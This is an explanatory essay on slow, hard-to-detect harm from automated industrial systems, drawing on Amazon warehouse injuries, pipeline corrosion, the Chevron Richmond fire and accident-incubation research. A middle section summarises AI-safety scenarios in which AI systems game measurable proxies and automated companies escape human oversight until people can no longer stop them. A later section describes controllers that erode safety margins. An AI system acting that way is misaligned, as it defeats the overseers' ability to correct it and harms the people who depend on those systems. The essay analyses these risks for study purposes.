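# Slow, Unnoticed Harm from Automated Industrial Systems

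## What slow harm from an automated industrial system is

Slow harm is damage that builds up in amounts too small for anyone to notice or to report as an accident. Automated industrial systems can cause it without any dramatic failure. Warehouse robots can set a pace that wears out workers' shoulders and backs, a pipeline can lose a little oil every day, corrosion can thin a pipe, and an instrument's readings can drift from the true value. This may go on for months or years, and the person who finds the damage is often an outsider, such as a labor inspector or a neighbor with a well.

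Sudden harm from industrial machines is better known than slow harm. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) describes how a one-ton robot at a Ford casting plant struck and killed Robert Williams in 1979. Williams, a 25-year-old worker, had climbed into a storage rack to speed things up. Schneier and Ottenheimer report 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, and they think the true number is higher. Deaths like these can at least be counted, because each has a date, a place and a victim.

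When someone runs an automated industrial system for one objective, slow harm is harm outside that objective that either arrives late or is spread so thinly over many people, places or days that no single part of it stands out. It can happen even when every part of the system works exactly as its designers intended.

The *objective* is the quantity that engineers or managers try to raise or lower, such as units per hour or cost per barrel. Real companies want many things at once, so "one objective" is a simplification. A practical test is to ask which number people react to within the hour when it moves the wrong way. If a conveyor jams, units per hour fall and someone responds right away. A worker's sore wrist doesn't change units per hour, at least until the worker goes home, so in that sense it lies outside the objective. The boundary isn't sharp, because injuries do eventually cost money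 through compensation and recruitment, but those costs reach the accounts late and under other headings.

A *constraint* is a limit the system must respect while it pursues the objective. A caged robot stops when someone opens the gate, even if that reduces output. A limit that gives way whenever output matters most is not really a constraint. Reveal's *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation based on Amazon's internal records, describes a trial in which warehouses rotated workers between jobs. The trial showed promise in reducing injuries, but half of the trial sites stopped the rotation for the week of Prime Day, Amazon's big summer sale.

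The *safety margin* is the distance between where a system runs and the point at which damage begins. Suppose a pipe has a wall 10 millimeters thick and will burst if the wall thins to 4. The margin is 6 millimeters. If corrosion removes 0.3 millimeters a year, the margin lasts 20 years, and throughout that time the pipe delivers as much as it did when new. Raising the pressure to increase the flow also reduces the margin, because the pipe then needs a thicker wall to keep from bursting. If it now bursts at 5 millimeters, a new pipe would last less than 17 years at the same rate of corrosion.

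*Latency* is the time between the start of a harm and the first sign of it, and it depends on what is measured. If nobody measures the wall of the same pipe, the first sign is the burst, and the latency is the full 20 years. A gauge that can distinguish a loss of half a millimeter from ordinary variation would give a sign in under two years. That smallest distinguishable loss is the gauge's *detection threshold*.

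### Two harms in one warehouse

On December 5, 2018, an automated machine at Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, punctured a nine-ounce can of bear repellent containing concentrated capsaicin, the main ingredient of pepper spray. According to The Washington Post's *Amazon warehouse bear spray incident leaves workers sickened in Robbinsville, N.J* (2018), someone called 911 at about 8:50 that morning, and about 80 workers reported trouble breathing. *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018) reported that 24 workers were taken to five hospitals, one in critical condition, and that medics treated 30 more at the scene. The warehouse had the all-clear by evening. The Associated Press' *Federal agency probing accident that sickened Amazon workers* reported that most of the patients went home the same day, and that the Occupational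 Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, would review the accident, which could take up to six months.

Morris (2018), in *Bear Repellent Discharge Sends 2 Dozen Amazon Employees to Hospital*, mistakenly wrote that the can had fallen off a shelf. Within a day, officials and reporters agreed that the machine was the cause.

OSHA inspectors had visited the same building in July 2015 after a complaint, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Amazon fulfillment center receives $7K fine, hazard alert letters*. On December 30, 2015, almost three years before the bear repellent incident, the agency sent Amazon a hazard alert letter, which is a warning without a penalty, about the strain of repeated bending, repeated exertion and standing through shifts of up to ten hours. Such work can cause musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries of the muscles,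 tendons, joints or nerves. Lee (2020), in *Amazon Workers' Injury Rate Higher Than Industry Average, Report Says*, identifies the site as a robotic warehouse.

The Department of Labor announced the letter in January 2016, but Amazon's injury rates, by Reveal's account, stayed secret for years. The Intercept's *How Amazon’s On-Site Emergency Care Endangers the Warehouse Workers* (2019) notes that in late November 2019, nearly four years after the letter, Reveal and The Atlantic reported that rates of serious injury at 23 Amazon warehouses had been more than double the industry average in 2018. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal inspectors again find ergonomic hazards, inadequate medical care* (2023) reports that OSHA cited Amazon over strain at another New Jersey site. Amazon points to a later settlement in which OSHA withdrew nine of ten such citations and the company accepted one,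 without any order to adopt new safety controls. There is therefore a dispute about how dangerous the work was, but not about whether the injury rates took years to become public.

The two harms differ on only one of the three conditions. Both came from a system run to move goods quickly, and neither showed up in the count of goods moved. But the capsaicin reached dozens of people within minutes, while the strain built up gradually. Reveal reported that workers who take items from the shelves had to handle about 100 an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. Ignoring breaks, a worker handling 400 items an hour would reach 4,000 times in a ten-hour shift, and no single reach would be an injury.

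Public records of such events fit the capsaicin exposure much better than the strain injuries. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from automated systems, lists 17 press reports for the bear repellent. Its entry for injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses, *Incident 125*, lists two, both by Reveal. Because an entry needs a date, the harm is dated to September 29, 2020, the day the investigation came out, although the injuries had been going on for years. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) attributes the difficulty to how this database and a similar one, AIAAIC, define an incident. Both treat it as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden.

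Seventeen against two is only a rough comparison, because it depends on what volunteers submitted and what newspapers printed. The bias toward sudden events is general, though. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, find that databases built from news reports tend to over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyzes 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, acknowledges the same weakness in its own data, because slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

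Robbinsville also shows why the *baseline*, the level of harm that people take as normal, deserves suspicion. During the 2015 inspection, OSHA found 26 injuries and illnesses that Amazon had left off its official logs, and proposed a $7,000 fine. The agency's area director warned that missing data "can mask patterns of injuries and illnesses". Type Investigations (2019), which worked with The Intercept, reported that recorded injuries at the warehouse rose nearly fourfold the following year, then fell back to the 2015 level. A regional safety manager told OSHA that the rise came from over-recording. The manager may be right, but the figures alone cannot settle whether the work became more dangerous, became less dangerous or stayed the same. Depending on which year people took as normal, they would see a crisis in 2016 or a great improvement in 2017, when only the paperwork may have changed.

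A rule can also be partly responsible for latency. The warehouse clinic's manual allowed its emergency technicians to treat injured workers for 14 days before referring them to an outside doctor. Type Investigations found that the limit was 21 days as of October 2018. An injury that needs only first aid does not have to go on the official log, so longer treatment at the clinic can also delay the first sign of harm for anyone who relies on the log.

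### Runaway

Some slow harms continue at a steady rate, and others grow. A few of the growing ones are cases of *runaway*, which is growth that continues because nothing the system measures acts to slow it. A home thermostat prevents runaway heating by measuring the room's temperature and switching the heater off when the room is warm enough. Without the thermometer, the heater would keep running, though in perfect working order, until the fuel ran out or someone opened the door and felt the heat.

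Production quotas in robotic warehouses came close to this. A computer counted the items each worker scanned per hour, and managers wrote up those who fell short. The robots brought goods so quickly that the expected work rate more than doubled and kept climbing, a former operations manager told Reveal. Any worker who met the target was evidence that it was feasible, even one whose hip hurt, because the scan count did not record pain.

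Amazon measured injuries in some detail, and its safety staff had monthly figures and goals for reducing the injury rate. But those figures were not connected to the quota. Among the dozens of safety initiatives in the internal reports from 2018 and 2019, Reveal found none that suggested lowering the quota. Someone may have suggested it in a meeting or in a document that Reveal did not obtain, and Amazon told reporters, as Lee records, that Reveal had mischaracterized its safety metric. Still, the case makes the definition more precise. A measurement restrains a system only if a bad reading changes what the system does, which a number in a monthly bulletin may not do.

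Runaway growth can occur while people still control the machine. Managers can approve every increase, each one small compared with the last. The growth continues until something outside the measured loop stops it, such as workers quitting, an inspector arriving or a part breaking.

### Three kinds of case

Slow harms end in different ways, and how they end affects how people find them. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) study what they call creeping crises, threats to society that develop over a long time while authorities do too little about them. They use an older scheme that sorts crises by how quickly they begin and end. Most slow industrial harm is smaller than a creeping crisis, but the scheme still applies fairly well.

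Some harm begins slowly and stays slow, as with strain injuries and most pollution. No final event forces people to respond, so the harm becomes a public issue only when someone adds up the small harms and persuades others that the total is important.

Other deterioration begins slowly and ends in a sudden accident, like the pipe that thins for 20 years and then bursts. The sociologist Barry Turner used the term *incubation period* for the time in which unnoticed problems build up before a disaster. The burst is obvious and investigators can trace it back to the corrosion, but by then the harm that early detection should have prevented has happened.

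In other cases, someone conceals the harm. *Accumulating trouble* (Beamish, 2000) describes an oil field in the Guadalupe Dunes of central California, where the Unocal Corporation spilled as much as 20 million gallons of petroleum over 38 years, fouling the groundwater and the beach. Beamish calls it a secret spill, although according to *Silent Spill* (2002), oil workers in the field, visiting regulators and local people who used the beach all knew of it. The national press ran nine stories on it between 1990 and 1996, compared with 504 on the Exxon Valdez, the tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989.

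Blame for an unnoticed harm depends on whether somebody ought to have looked, while blame for a concealed one depends on who knew, since when, and what they told others. An operator may also be unable to see the damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes this point about AI systems, whose builders and operators may have no way to detect effects spread thinly over many people.

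The difference is smaller for detection. Whether a company hides an injury or never learns of it, the injury is missing from the company's log, so finding it requires a source that the company does not write. At Robbinsville, OSHA's team interviewed workers, who confirmed that supervisors discouraged them from reporting injuries. (Amazon denies trying to keep its records low.) A concealed harm can be easier to find because somebody already knows about it and may talk. But many people knew about the harm at Guadalupe for a long time, so searchers can't count on someone talking.

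Slow failures may be harder to detect than sudden ones, or they may just attract less attention. The remedies differ, so anyone who has to find slow harm early, or judge whether others looked for it properly, should first ask which is true. The next step is to list the harms that the system is not told to avoid, then choose what to count and set alarms that can detect small, steady losses. Automatic controls need a separate check because a controller can hold a reading steady while the equipment behind it decays. If a harm turns up, the searcher has to show that the automated system caused it, and someone then has to decide whether to slow or stop the system.

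## Why slow failures are said to be harder to detect than sudden ones

The belief that slow failures are harder to detect than sudden ones comes mainly from two groups. From the 1970s on, sociologists and engineers who studied accidents found that many disasters had been building up for years. More recently, AI safety researchers have argued that AI could do great damage in the same gradual way. Both groups rely more on case histories and imagined scenarios than on measurements of how long people take to find each kind of failure.

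"Harder to detect" can mean harder to notice once it has happened or harder to see coming. An explosion is easy to notice but may give no warning. A gauge can show that a pipe is thinning years before it fails, but without one the thinning goes unnoticed. A slow failure could therefore be harder to notice than a sudden one and still be easier to prevent.

### Disasters that build up for years

On October 21, 1966, a heap of waste from a coal mine slid down a mountainside onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Turner, the sociologist who introduced the term *incubation period*, compared the public inquiry into Aberfan with inquiries into two other disasters. In a 1976 article, excerpted in the retrospective *Barry Turner*, he concluded that all three "had been incubating for a number of years". His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) extended the method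 to 11 years of British accidents.

In Turner's scheme, people begin with shared beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. During the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people either miss them or misread them. Then a precipitating event exposes what has built up, and the damage follows at once. After the rescue, people revise their beliefs. Turner blamed the misreading on fairly ordinary habits, such as dismissing complaints from outsiders, being reluctant to fear the worst, and focusing on a "decoy", a visible problem that distracts from a larger one. The organizations around Aberfan, for example, saw other dangers in mining but believed that the tips (heaps of mining waste) posed no threat.

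There were warnings during the incubation period at Aberfan, though. In October 1944, almost 22 years before the disaster, another tip at the village collapsed, and its waste traveled about 500 meters. In 1963, three years before the disaster, local officials wrote to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school below.

Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* relays a summary of Turner's explanation of why warnings fail. Sometimes the information is completely unknown. In other cases people note it without appreciating it, fail to put the pieces together, don't pass bad news up to senior managers, or have no category for it. Only the first is a failure of detection in the strict sense, because in the other cases somebody already has the sign. Choo's *Organizational Disasters* (2008) likewise describes warning signals that organizations filter out or fail to recognize. Turner's work is therefore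 good evidence that people fail to *recognize* slow failures, but weaker evidence that slow failures are hard to detect.

In a 1997 paper, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained why the build-up tends to go in one direction. He pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, workers are overloaded if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers move away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers move away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to reduce the safety margin, which is the distance between the work and the accident boundary. That boundary is usually the hardest of the three to see.

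Rasmussen illustrated his model with several disasters, including the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The disaster killed 193 people. The model needs a small change for an automated warehouse, where workers have less room to look for an easier way because a computer counts every scan they make, but still face pressure from cost.

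The American sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why people inside an organization don't notice gradual change. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had first found erosion on an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage, judged it acceptable and kept flying. The erosion they found on later flights resembled damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. In passages collected in *Barry Turner*, she confirms Turner's findings about information and adds that competition, NASA's structure and its regulatory environment affected who knew what.

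Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, took the idea further in *Drift into Failure* (2011). One of his main cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The threads of a nut had worn away, so it no longer held the screw that adjusted the horizontal part of the tail. Over the years, the interval at which mechanics were supposed to grease this assembly had grown in several approved steps from about 300 flight hours to about 2,550.

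According to Ansell, Dekker credits Turner with opening up the subject but calls his approach too "Newtonian", or too mechanical and focused on the broken component. For Dekker, drift occurs as an organization adapts to competing demands, and each adaptation can look sensible when people make it. This makes slow harm harder to detect, because an inspector who looks for a faulty part or a broken rule might find neither for years.

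Flight 261 is a slightly awkward example of that difficulty, because mechanics could measure the part that was wearing out. In September 1997, more than two years before the crash, they found the wear exactly at the permitted limit. A later shift measured again, got a lower figure and returned the airplane to service.

### Gradual failure in AI safety

Most of the gradual failures AI researchers have described haven't happened yet. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts a "slow-rolling catastrophe" with the more familiar story of a malicious AI seizing power. Christiano argues that machine learning is very good at pursuing goals people can measure quickly, and much worse at pursuing those they can't. For example, a police force might use it to reduce *reported* crime without preventing crime. For a while people notice such gaps and choose better measures. Eventually the system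 becomes too complicated for them to correct, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Much of this mechanism doesn't require advanced AI. If a company rewards managers for a low number of recorded injuries, they may prevent injuries or simply leave them unrecorded. The missing entries inspectors found at Amazon's Robbinsville warehouse are the kind of gap Christiano has in mind, although they don't show that anyone there was pursuing a target.

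In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines a "production web" of automated companies. Software first takes over management, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated firms then trade mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They also sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

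Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. The ending is the same each time because competition drives the process, and it doesn't much matter which company takes which step. In all three versions, people eventually realize what is happening, but by then they depend on the companies and can't stop them. The story is therefore about losing the ability to stop the process at least as much as failing to notice it.

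In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) states the contrast between sudden and gradual catastrophe more formally. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this second hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and economic instability make one another worse.

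Kasirzadeh's account closely resembles Turner's incubation period, on the scale of a civilization. Kasirzadeh discusses what to consider when setting a critical threshold but leaves the evaluation of thresholds to other work, and without a threshold nobody can say how much safety margin is left.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply may be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but together the replies make it harder for the person to consider another explanation. Their "Trajectory Neglect Thesis" is that people underestimate such harms when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

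Li and colleagues give three reasons slow harm is harder to detect. There may be no striking moment or document to draw attention to it. The cause is uncertain because users bring their own beliefs and troubles to the conversation. The harm is also difficult to measure because researchers must first choose an outcome, a baseline and a period of observation. Li and colleagues also warn against concluding that a system is safe for long-term use just because a sample of its replies contained no unacceptable ones. A warehouse manager would make a similar mistake by declaring a job safe for ten years after watching a hundred lifts without an injury.

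Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that a failure can weaken the people and institutions that would have caught it. They use the term *calibration debt* for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. Each satisfactory use increases trust, and severe failures may be too rare to bring it back down. If reviewers check fewer of a system's decisions as their trust grows, that alone could let a slow decline in its quality go unnoticed.

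The evidence behind these works varies a lot. Turner and Vaughan worked from records of real accidents. Dekker also draws on real accidents, but uses them to support a broad theory. Rasmussen offers a model, Christiano and Critch describe scenarios, and Kasirzadeh makes a philosophical argument. Li and colleagues use findings about social media to suggest what to investigate in chatbots, but do not treat them as proof. Kasneci and Kasneci call their paper a perspective and give no estimate of how common the failures are. None of these works compares how long people took to find slow failures with how long they took to find sudden ones.

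### Four claims that need separate tests

The general argument that slow failures are harder to detect than sudden ones combines four claims, each of which could be true or false independently: slow harm produces no event to report, it has no moment of change, it has no single victim or cause, and the baseline shifts along with the harm.

Slow harm often does involve distinct events, despite the claim that there is no event to report. A tip collapsed in 1944, NASA's engineers recorded O-ring erosion after particular flights, and Alaska Airlines' mechanics wrote down a measurement. But slow harm often lacks an event big enough to meet a reporting system's rules. A sore wrist that needs only first aid stays off an employer's official injury log. Similarly, each reply from the chatbot imagined by Li and colleagues passes a check for prohibited content.

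Records of many small signs from well before the serious damage would count against the claim that slow failures are harder to detect, because they would show that people had the reports and failed to add them up. The claim does hold when even a careful observer with full access would find nothing, as with a leak smaller than the error of the only meter on the line. The remedy in that case is a better instrument or method.

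People notice contrasts, and a steady decline offers very little. But harm can grow gradually even when its cause is sudden. A company installs robots on a particular day and raises a quota in a particular week. Investigators could list each time Alaska Airlines extended its greasing interval. Someone who sees no jump in the injury figures can still look for an earlier jump in the work rate.

This claim is therefore weaker when a change in the harm follows a dated change in how people ran the system, and more convincing when the cause is also gradual, as with corrosion or a drifting instrument. Christiano writes only that there may be no point at which *consensus* recognizes the failure, so individuals could still have recognized it much earlier, as some did at Aberfan.

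**No single victim or cause.** When many people each suffer a little, nobody may have enough reason to complain. When several causes contribute, any one of them can be excused by blaming the others. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot. The chatbot may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using the chatbot because they are isolated, or both.

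This claim would fail if the harm were concentrated. A warehouse's overall injury rate combines the workers who pick items from shelves with the office staff. If pickers are injured several times as often, the harm has identifiable victims and a likely cause that the overall rate doesn't show. Research on adolescents and social media, cited by Li and colleagues, gives a similar reason to look at differences within a group. The link between use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest.

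The claim also fails for harms with a distinctive cause. Mesothelioma is a cancer that typically appears decades after exposure to asbestos, yet its cause is relatively easy to identify once cases appear. The disease is so rare otherwise that even a small cluster points to asbestos. Back pain is much harder to trace because so many people have it for other reasons. The difficulty therefore depends on how common the harm is without the suspected cause, not only on how slowly it develops.

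Slow harm can go undetected when each measurement is compared only with the one before it. Suppose a pipe's wall thins by 0.3 millimeters a year, and the inspectors' gauge can detect only losses of 0.5 millimeters or more. An inspector who compares each reading with the previous year's won't be able to tell the loss from ordinary variation in any year before the pipe bursts. An inspector who uses the same gauge but compares each reading with the pipe's original thickness will detect a loss of 0.6 millimeters after two years.

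NASA's engineers were somewhat like the inspector who uses last year's reading, because past damage affected how they judged new damage. At Alaska Airlines, the final greasing interval was about eight and a half times the original, though no single extension was nearly that large. This is the best supported of the four claims because it rests on documented decisions as well as arithmetic.

The claim that slow failures are harder to detect would be weaker if organizations normally kept a fixed reference and acted on it. Some references are easy to find, such as a pipe's original thickness, the injury rate before the robots arrived, or the industry average. Reveal's journalists used the industry average when they reported on Amazon's warehouses. But if every company in an industry adopts the same robots and quotas, the average will rise too, and each company will look normal beside the others.

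### Objections and replies

#### Slow harm leaves more time to correct it

Engineers can inspect a pipe every year during the 20 years it takes to burst, but some sudden accidents leave no time for inspection. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in certain complex systems, small failures combine in ways that nobody expects and operators can't understand. If the parts of the system are also tightly connected, the operators have no time to intervene. Corrosion is an easier problem because an engineer can predict it, measure it, and order a new pipe well in advance.

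This objection is right for many physical harms, and it shows that slow failures are not inherently undetectable. Engineers can calculate how long an alarm needs to detect a small, steady loss, and it may take weeks or years.

The best reply is that time helps only if someone uses it, and waiting can make correction harder. In Critch's scenario, people become dependent on the companies while they wait. Kasneci and Kasneci worry that an organization may keep human reviewers in name while losing the ability to check a system's decisions. Christiano raises the possibility that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the larger problem.

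Data on strain injuries comes from injured workers, so a company that waits three years for a convincing trend has also had three years of injuries, and some of the damage may be permanent. If it waits for a trend in a thinning pipe, it loses only steel as long as the wall holds.

#### Incubation periods are visible only afterward

After a disaster, an investigator knows which letter mattered, but beforehand it was in a pile with letters about many other things. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports that supporters of Perrow's theory considered the idea of incubation useful only in hindsight. An incubation period also has no natural starting point, because an investigator who goes further back will nearly always find another relevant decision. Turner knew about the problem and cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in light of what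 they learned later.

Many of the signs did exist at the time. Engineers had found erosion on the O-rings before the *Challenger* accident, for example. But this only partly answers the concern about hindsight, because investigators still know the outcome when they select which of the many signs to cite.

It is better to choose the warning sign before knowing the outcome. Scott Snook studied how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people, and described a process he called *practical drift*. As Williams and Yampolskiy explain it, people gradually depart from the written procedure because their own way is more efficient. An inspector can measure this without waiting for an accident by comparing what the procedure requires with what the workers do.

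Measuring the departure doesn't show that it is dangerous, though. Workers often depart from procedures because the procedures are bad. To learn whether practical drift predicts accidents, researchers would have to record it at many sites, including sites that never have an accident.

#### The known cases are only the ones that somebody found

Perrow made a related criticism, reprinted in *Barry Turner*, that accident investigations examine systems that failed and leave out similar systems that didn't. If most organizations ignore some complaints and relax some precautions, finding both before a disaster explains very little.

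The presidential commission on the *Challenger* accident noted that managers had looked for an effect of temperature by comparing only the flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear pattern. The pattern was obvious when the commission included the undamaged flights, for which data had existed all along. There had been damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above.

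Selection bias also makes it hard to judge how detectable slow harm is. People find nearly all explosions but an unknown share of small leaks. The slow harms on record could be ones that were unusually easy to find, which would make slow harm look more detectable than it is. Or they could be unusually severe cases that investigators studied because they had stayed hidden so long, which would make it look less detectable. The recorded cases alone aren't enough to tell which is true. Treating the absence of known cases as further proof that slow harm is hard to detect makes the claim impossible to test.

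A fair test of the claim that slow harm usually escapes detection would be to search randomly chosen warehouses and pipelines thoroughly and compare the results with what routine reporting had already found. If the searches turned up very little that was new, the claim would be much weaker. The 2015 inspection at Robbinsville came close to such a test, but it followed a complaint, so the building wasn't chosen at random.

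#### Not every diffuse harm is a safety failure

Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word "safety" has expanded in two directions. They start from a common engineering definition, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, the word now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder degrees of harm, such as effects on mood. They take no position on whether this is progress overall, but warn that the word will stop being useful if everything is a safety issue.

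The journalist Reed Albergotti asks readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination and help laid-off workers keep their jobs. He argues that OSHA can protect people from physical harm because it doesn't have to do everything else.

Slow industrial harm clearly fits the older definition. A damaged shoulder is harm to health, a corroded pipe is harm to property, and oil in the groundwater is harm to the environment. The agency in Albergotti's example also wrote to Amazon in 2015 about repeated bending and exertion, so it evidently considered gradual strain part of its job.

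Part of the objection still holds. Fearnley and Habli note that safety assessments have traditionally given priority to direct and immediate harms, and slow harm isn't immediate. Also, most people who work on their feet are sore at the end of some days, so counting every ache as a safety failure would make the count useless. The first-aid rule for injury logs sets a threshold, but any threshold will leave out some early signs of serious injury.

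The objection has more force against the broader AI arguments. A loss of trust in institutions, which is part of Kasirzadeh's scenario, is hard to classify as harm to health, property or the environment, at least until it leads to something else. Li and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They point out that a change in a user isn't necessarily harm, since people often ask for advice because they want to change. They require anyone who alleges harm to specify the bad outcome and examine how it relates to the use of AI. The same rule works for a warehouse or a pipeline. Anyone looking for slow harm should first be able to name what might be getting damaged, such as a picker's shoulder, a village's drinking water or the wall of a pipe.

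## Listing the harms that the system is not told to avoid

The list should start from the objective, because the objective determines which way people or software will push the system. The list should include anything that gets worse as they push it that way and that no limit protects.

### Why an optimizer moves to its limits

An *optimizer* is a program that searches for the settings that maximize some objective. Suppose a refinery unit produces more as it gets hotter, and engineers have set a limit of 650 degrees. The best setting can't be 640, because 641 would produce more. The same is true of every temperature below 650, so the best permitted setting is the limit itself.

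An optimizer with several settings raises each one until a limit stops it. Refinery planners often use linear models, in which the objective is a weighted sum of the settings, and these models have a best point at a corner where several limits meet. An optimizer stops short of every limit only if going further would lower the objective, for instance because the extra fuel costs more than the extra product is worth.

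Fuel affects the optimizer's choice because somebody put its cost into the calculation, but harm is often left out. For example, the pipe with a 6-millimeter margin loses 0.3 millimeters a year and lasts 20 years. If running the unit hotter adds 1% to output but increases the loss to 0.4 millimeters a year, the pipe lasts only 15 years. The extra output appears in the figures within the hour. The five lost years don't appear anywhere, so they don't affect the optimizer's choice.

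Engineers can correct this by adding a limit on wall loss, or by subtracting the cost of a new pipe from the value of the output. Subtracting a cost works well enough for pipes, because wearing one out early is sometimes worth the money if somebody replaces it in time. It is a poor way to protect a worker's shoulder, because the highest-scoring plan will include the injury once the extra output is worth more than the price assigned to it.

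### How the safety margin disappears

The essay *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* describes an imaginary controller for a crude unit, the part of a refinery that heats crude oil and separates it by boiling point. Engineers train the controller to maximize throughput and correctly forbid it to exceed the equipment's limits, such as the maximum furnace temperature. It learns that running very close to those limits raises production by 1–2%. This breaks no rule, but a small upset, such as a sticky valve or a drifting instrument, can then push the unit out of control. The essay names no plant where this has happened, but it says that many control systems already tend to run close to limits without being fully autonomous.

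Some arithmetic shows how quickly the margin goes. Assume that readings follow a normal distribution around their average, with a standard deviation of 1% of the limit. If the average is 3% below the limit, the limit is three standard deviations away and about 0.13% of readings exceed it. If the average is 1% below, about 16% do. For a sensor that takes one reading a minute, the daily numbers look like this:

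| Average below the limit by | Share of readings over the limit | Readings over the limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.13% | 2 |
| 2% | 2.3% | 33 |
| 1% | 16% | 228 |
| 0% | 50% | 720 |

Raising the average from 3% below the limit to 1% below it produces nearly 120 times as many readings over the limit. Whether this is a violation depends on how engineers wrote the rule. If the limit applies to the daily average, an average 1% below it still complies.

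Real plants fit this model only roughly. Readings a minute apart resemble each other, so the excursions would tend to come in long runs. Big upsets may also be more common than a normal distribution predicts.

A better controller holds the readings steadier, so engineers can run closer to the limit without exceeding it more often. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5%, the average can be just 1.5% below the limit with the same 0.13% of readings over it. This is a good reason to run closer to the limit if damage happens only above it. But many kinds of corrosion also continue below the limit, and go faster as the metal gets hotter. Running closer to the limit raises the average temperature, so the pipe can wear out sooner even if the readings exceed the limit no more often than before.

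Human operators may also keep safety margins that nobody has written down. For example, an operator might run a furnace slightly cooler than the manual allows, perhaps because of a problem years ago. Software given only the written limits will use up that margin. Before installing such software, engineers should compare the written limits with how the plant has been run and ask the operators about any differences.

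### The Chevron Richmond refinery fire

On August 6, 2012, a pipe burst in the crude unit of Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), a cloud of flammable vapor engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen had just got out when the cloud caught fire, about two minutes after the release. The other, a firefighter sitting in a fire engine, escaped through the flames in protective clothing. Six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought treatment for problems such as chest pain, headaches and shortness of breath, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

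The pipe had thinned through *sulfidation corrosion*, in which sulfur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel. This kind of corrosion tends to thin a wide area fairly evenly, so a pipe may burst without first leaking from a small hole.

The wall of the piece that burst was originally 0.322 inches thick. According to the CSB's draft *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013), it lost about a third of that thickness between 1976 and 2002. Over the next ten years it lost another 57% of the original thickness, leaving 0.03 inches at the thinnest point. The average yearly loss therefore rose from about 1.3% of the original thickness to 5.7%, roughly four and a half times the earlier rate. The comparison is approximate, because the 2002 measurement may not have been taken at the spot that later became thinnest. But if the earlier rate had continued, more than half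 of the wall would have been left in 2012.

The pipe corroded faster partly because the crude oil changed. The refinery used more foreign crude, and the percentage of sulfur in its crude rose by nearly 85% between 1984 and 2012, including a jump of 32% from 1998 to 1999. The oil in the pipe also got hotter, from 625°F in 1992 to 680°F in 2002. Chevron had also shut down equipment in 1991 that removed hydrogen sulfide, the most corrosive of the sulfur compounds, without reviewing how this would affect the pipe.

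The CSB notes that refiners increasingly buy cheaper "opportunity crudes", which may contain more sulfur, and that crude oil can account for up to 90% of a refinery's operating costs. This case is linked to cost-driven operation rather than a computer's decision, because people chose the crude, ran the line hotter and decided when to replace the pipe.

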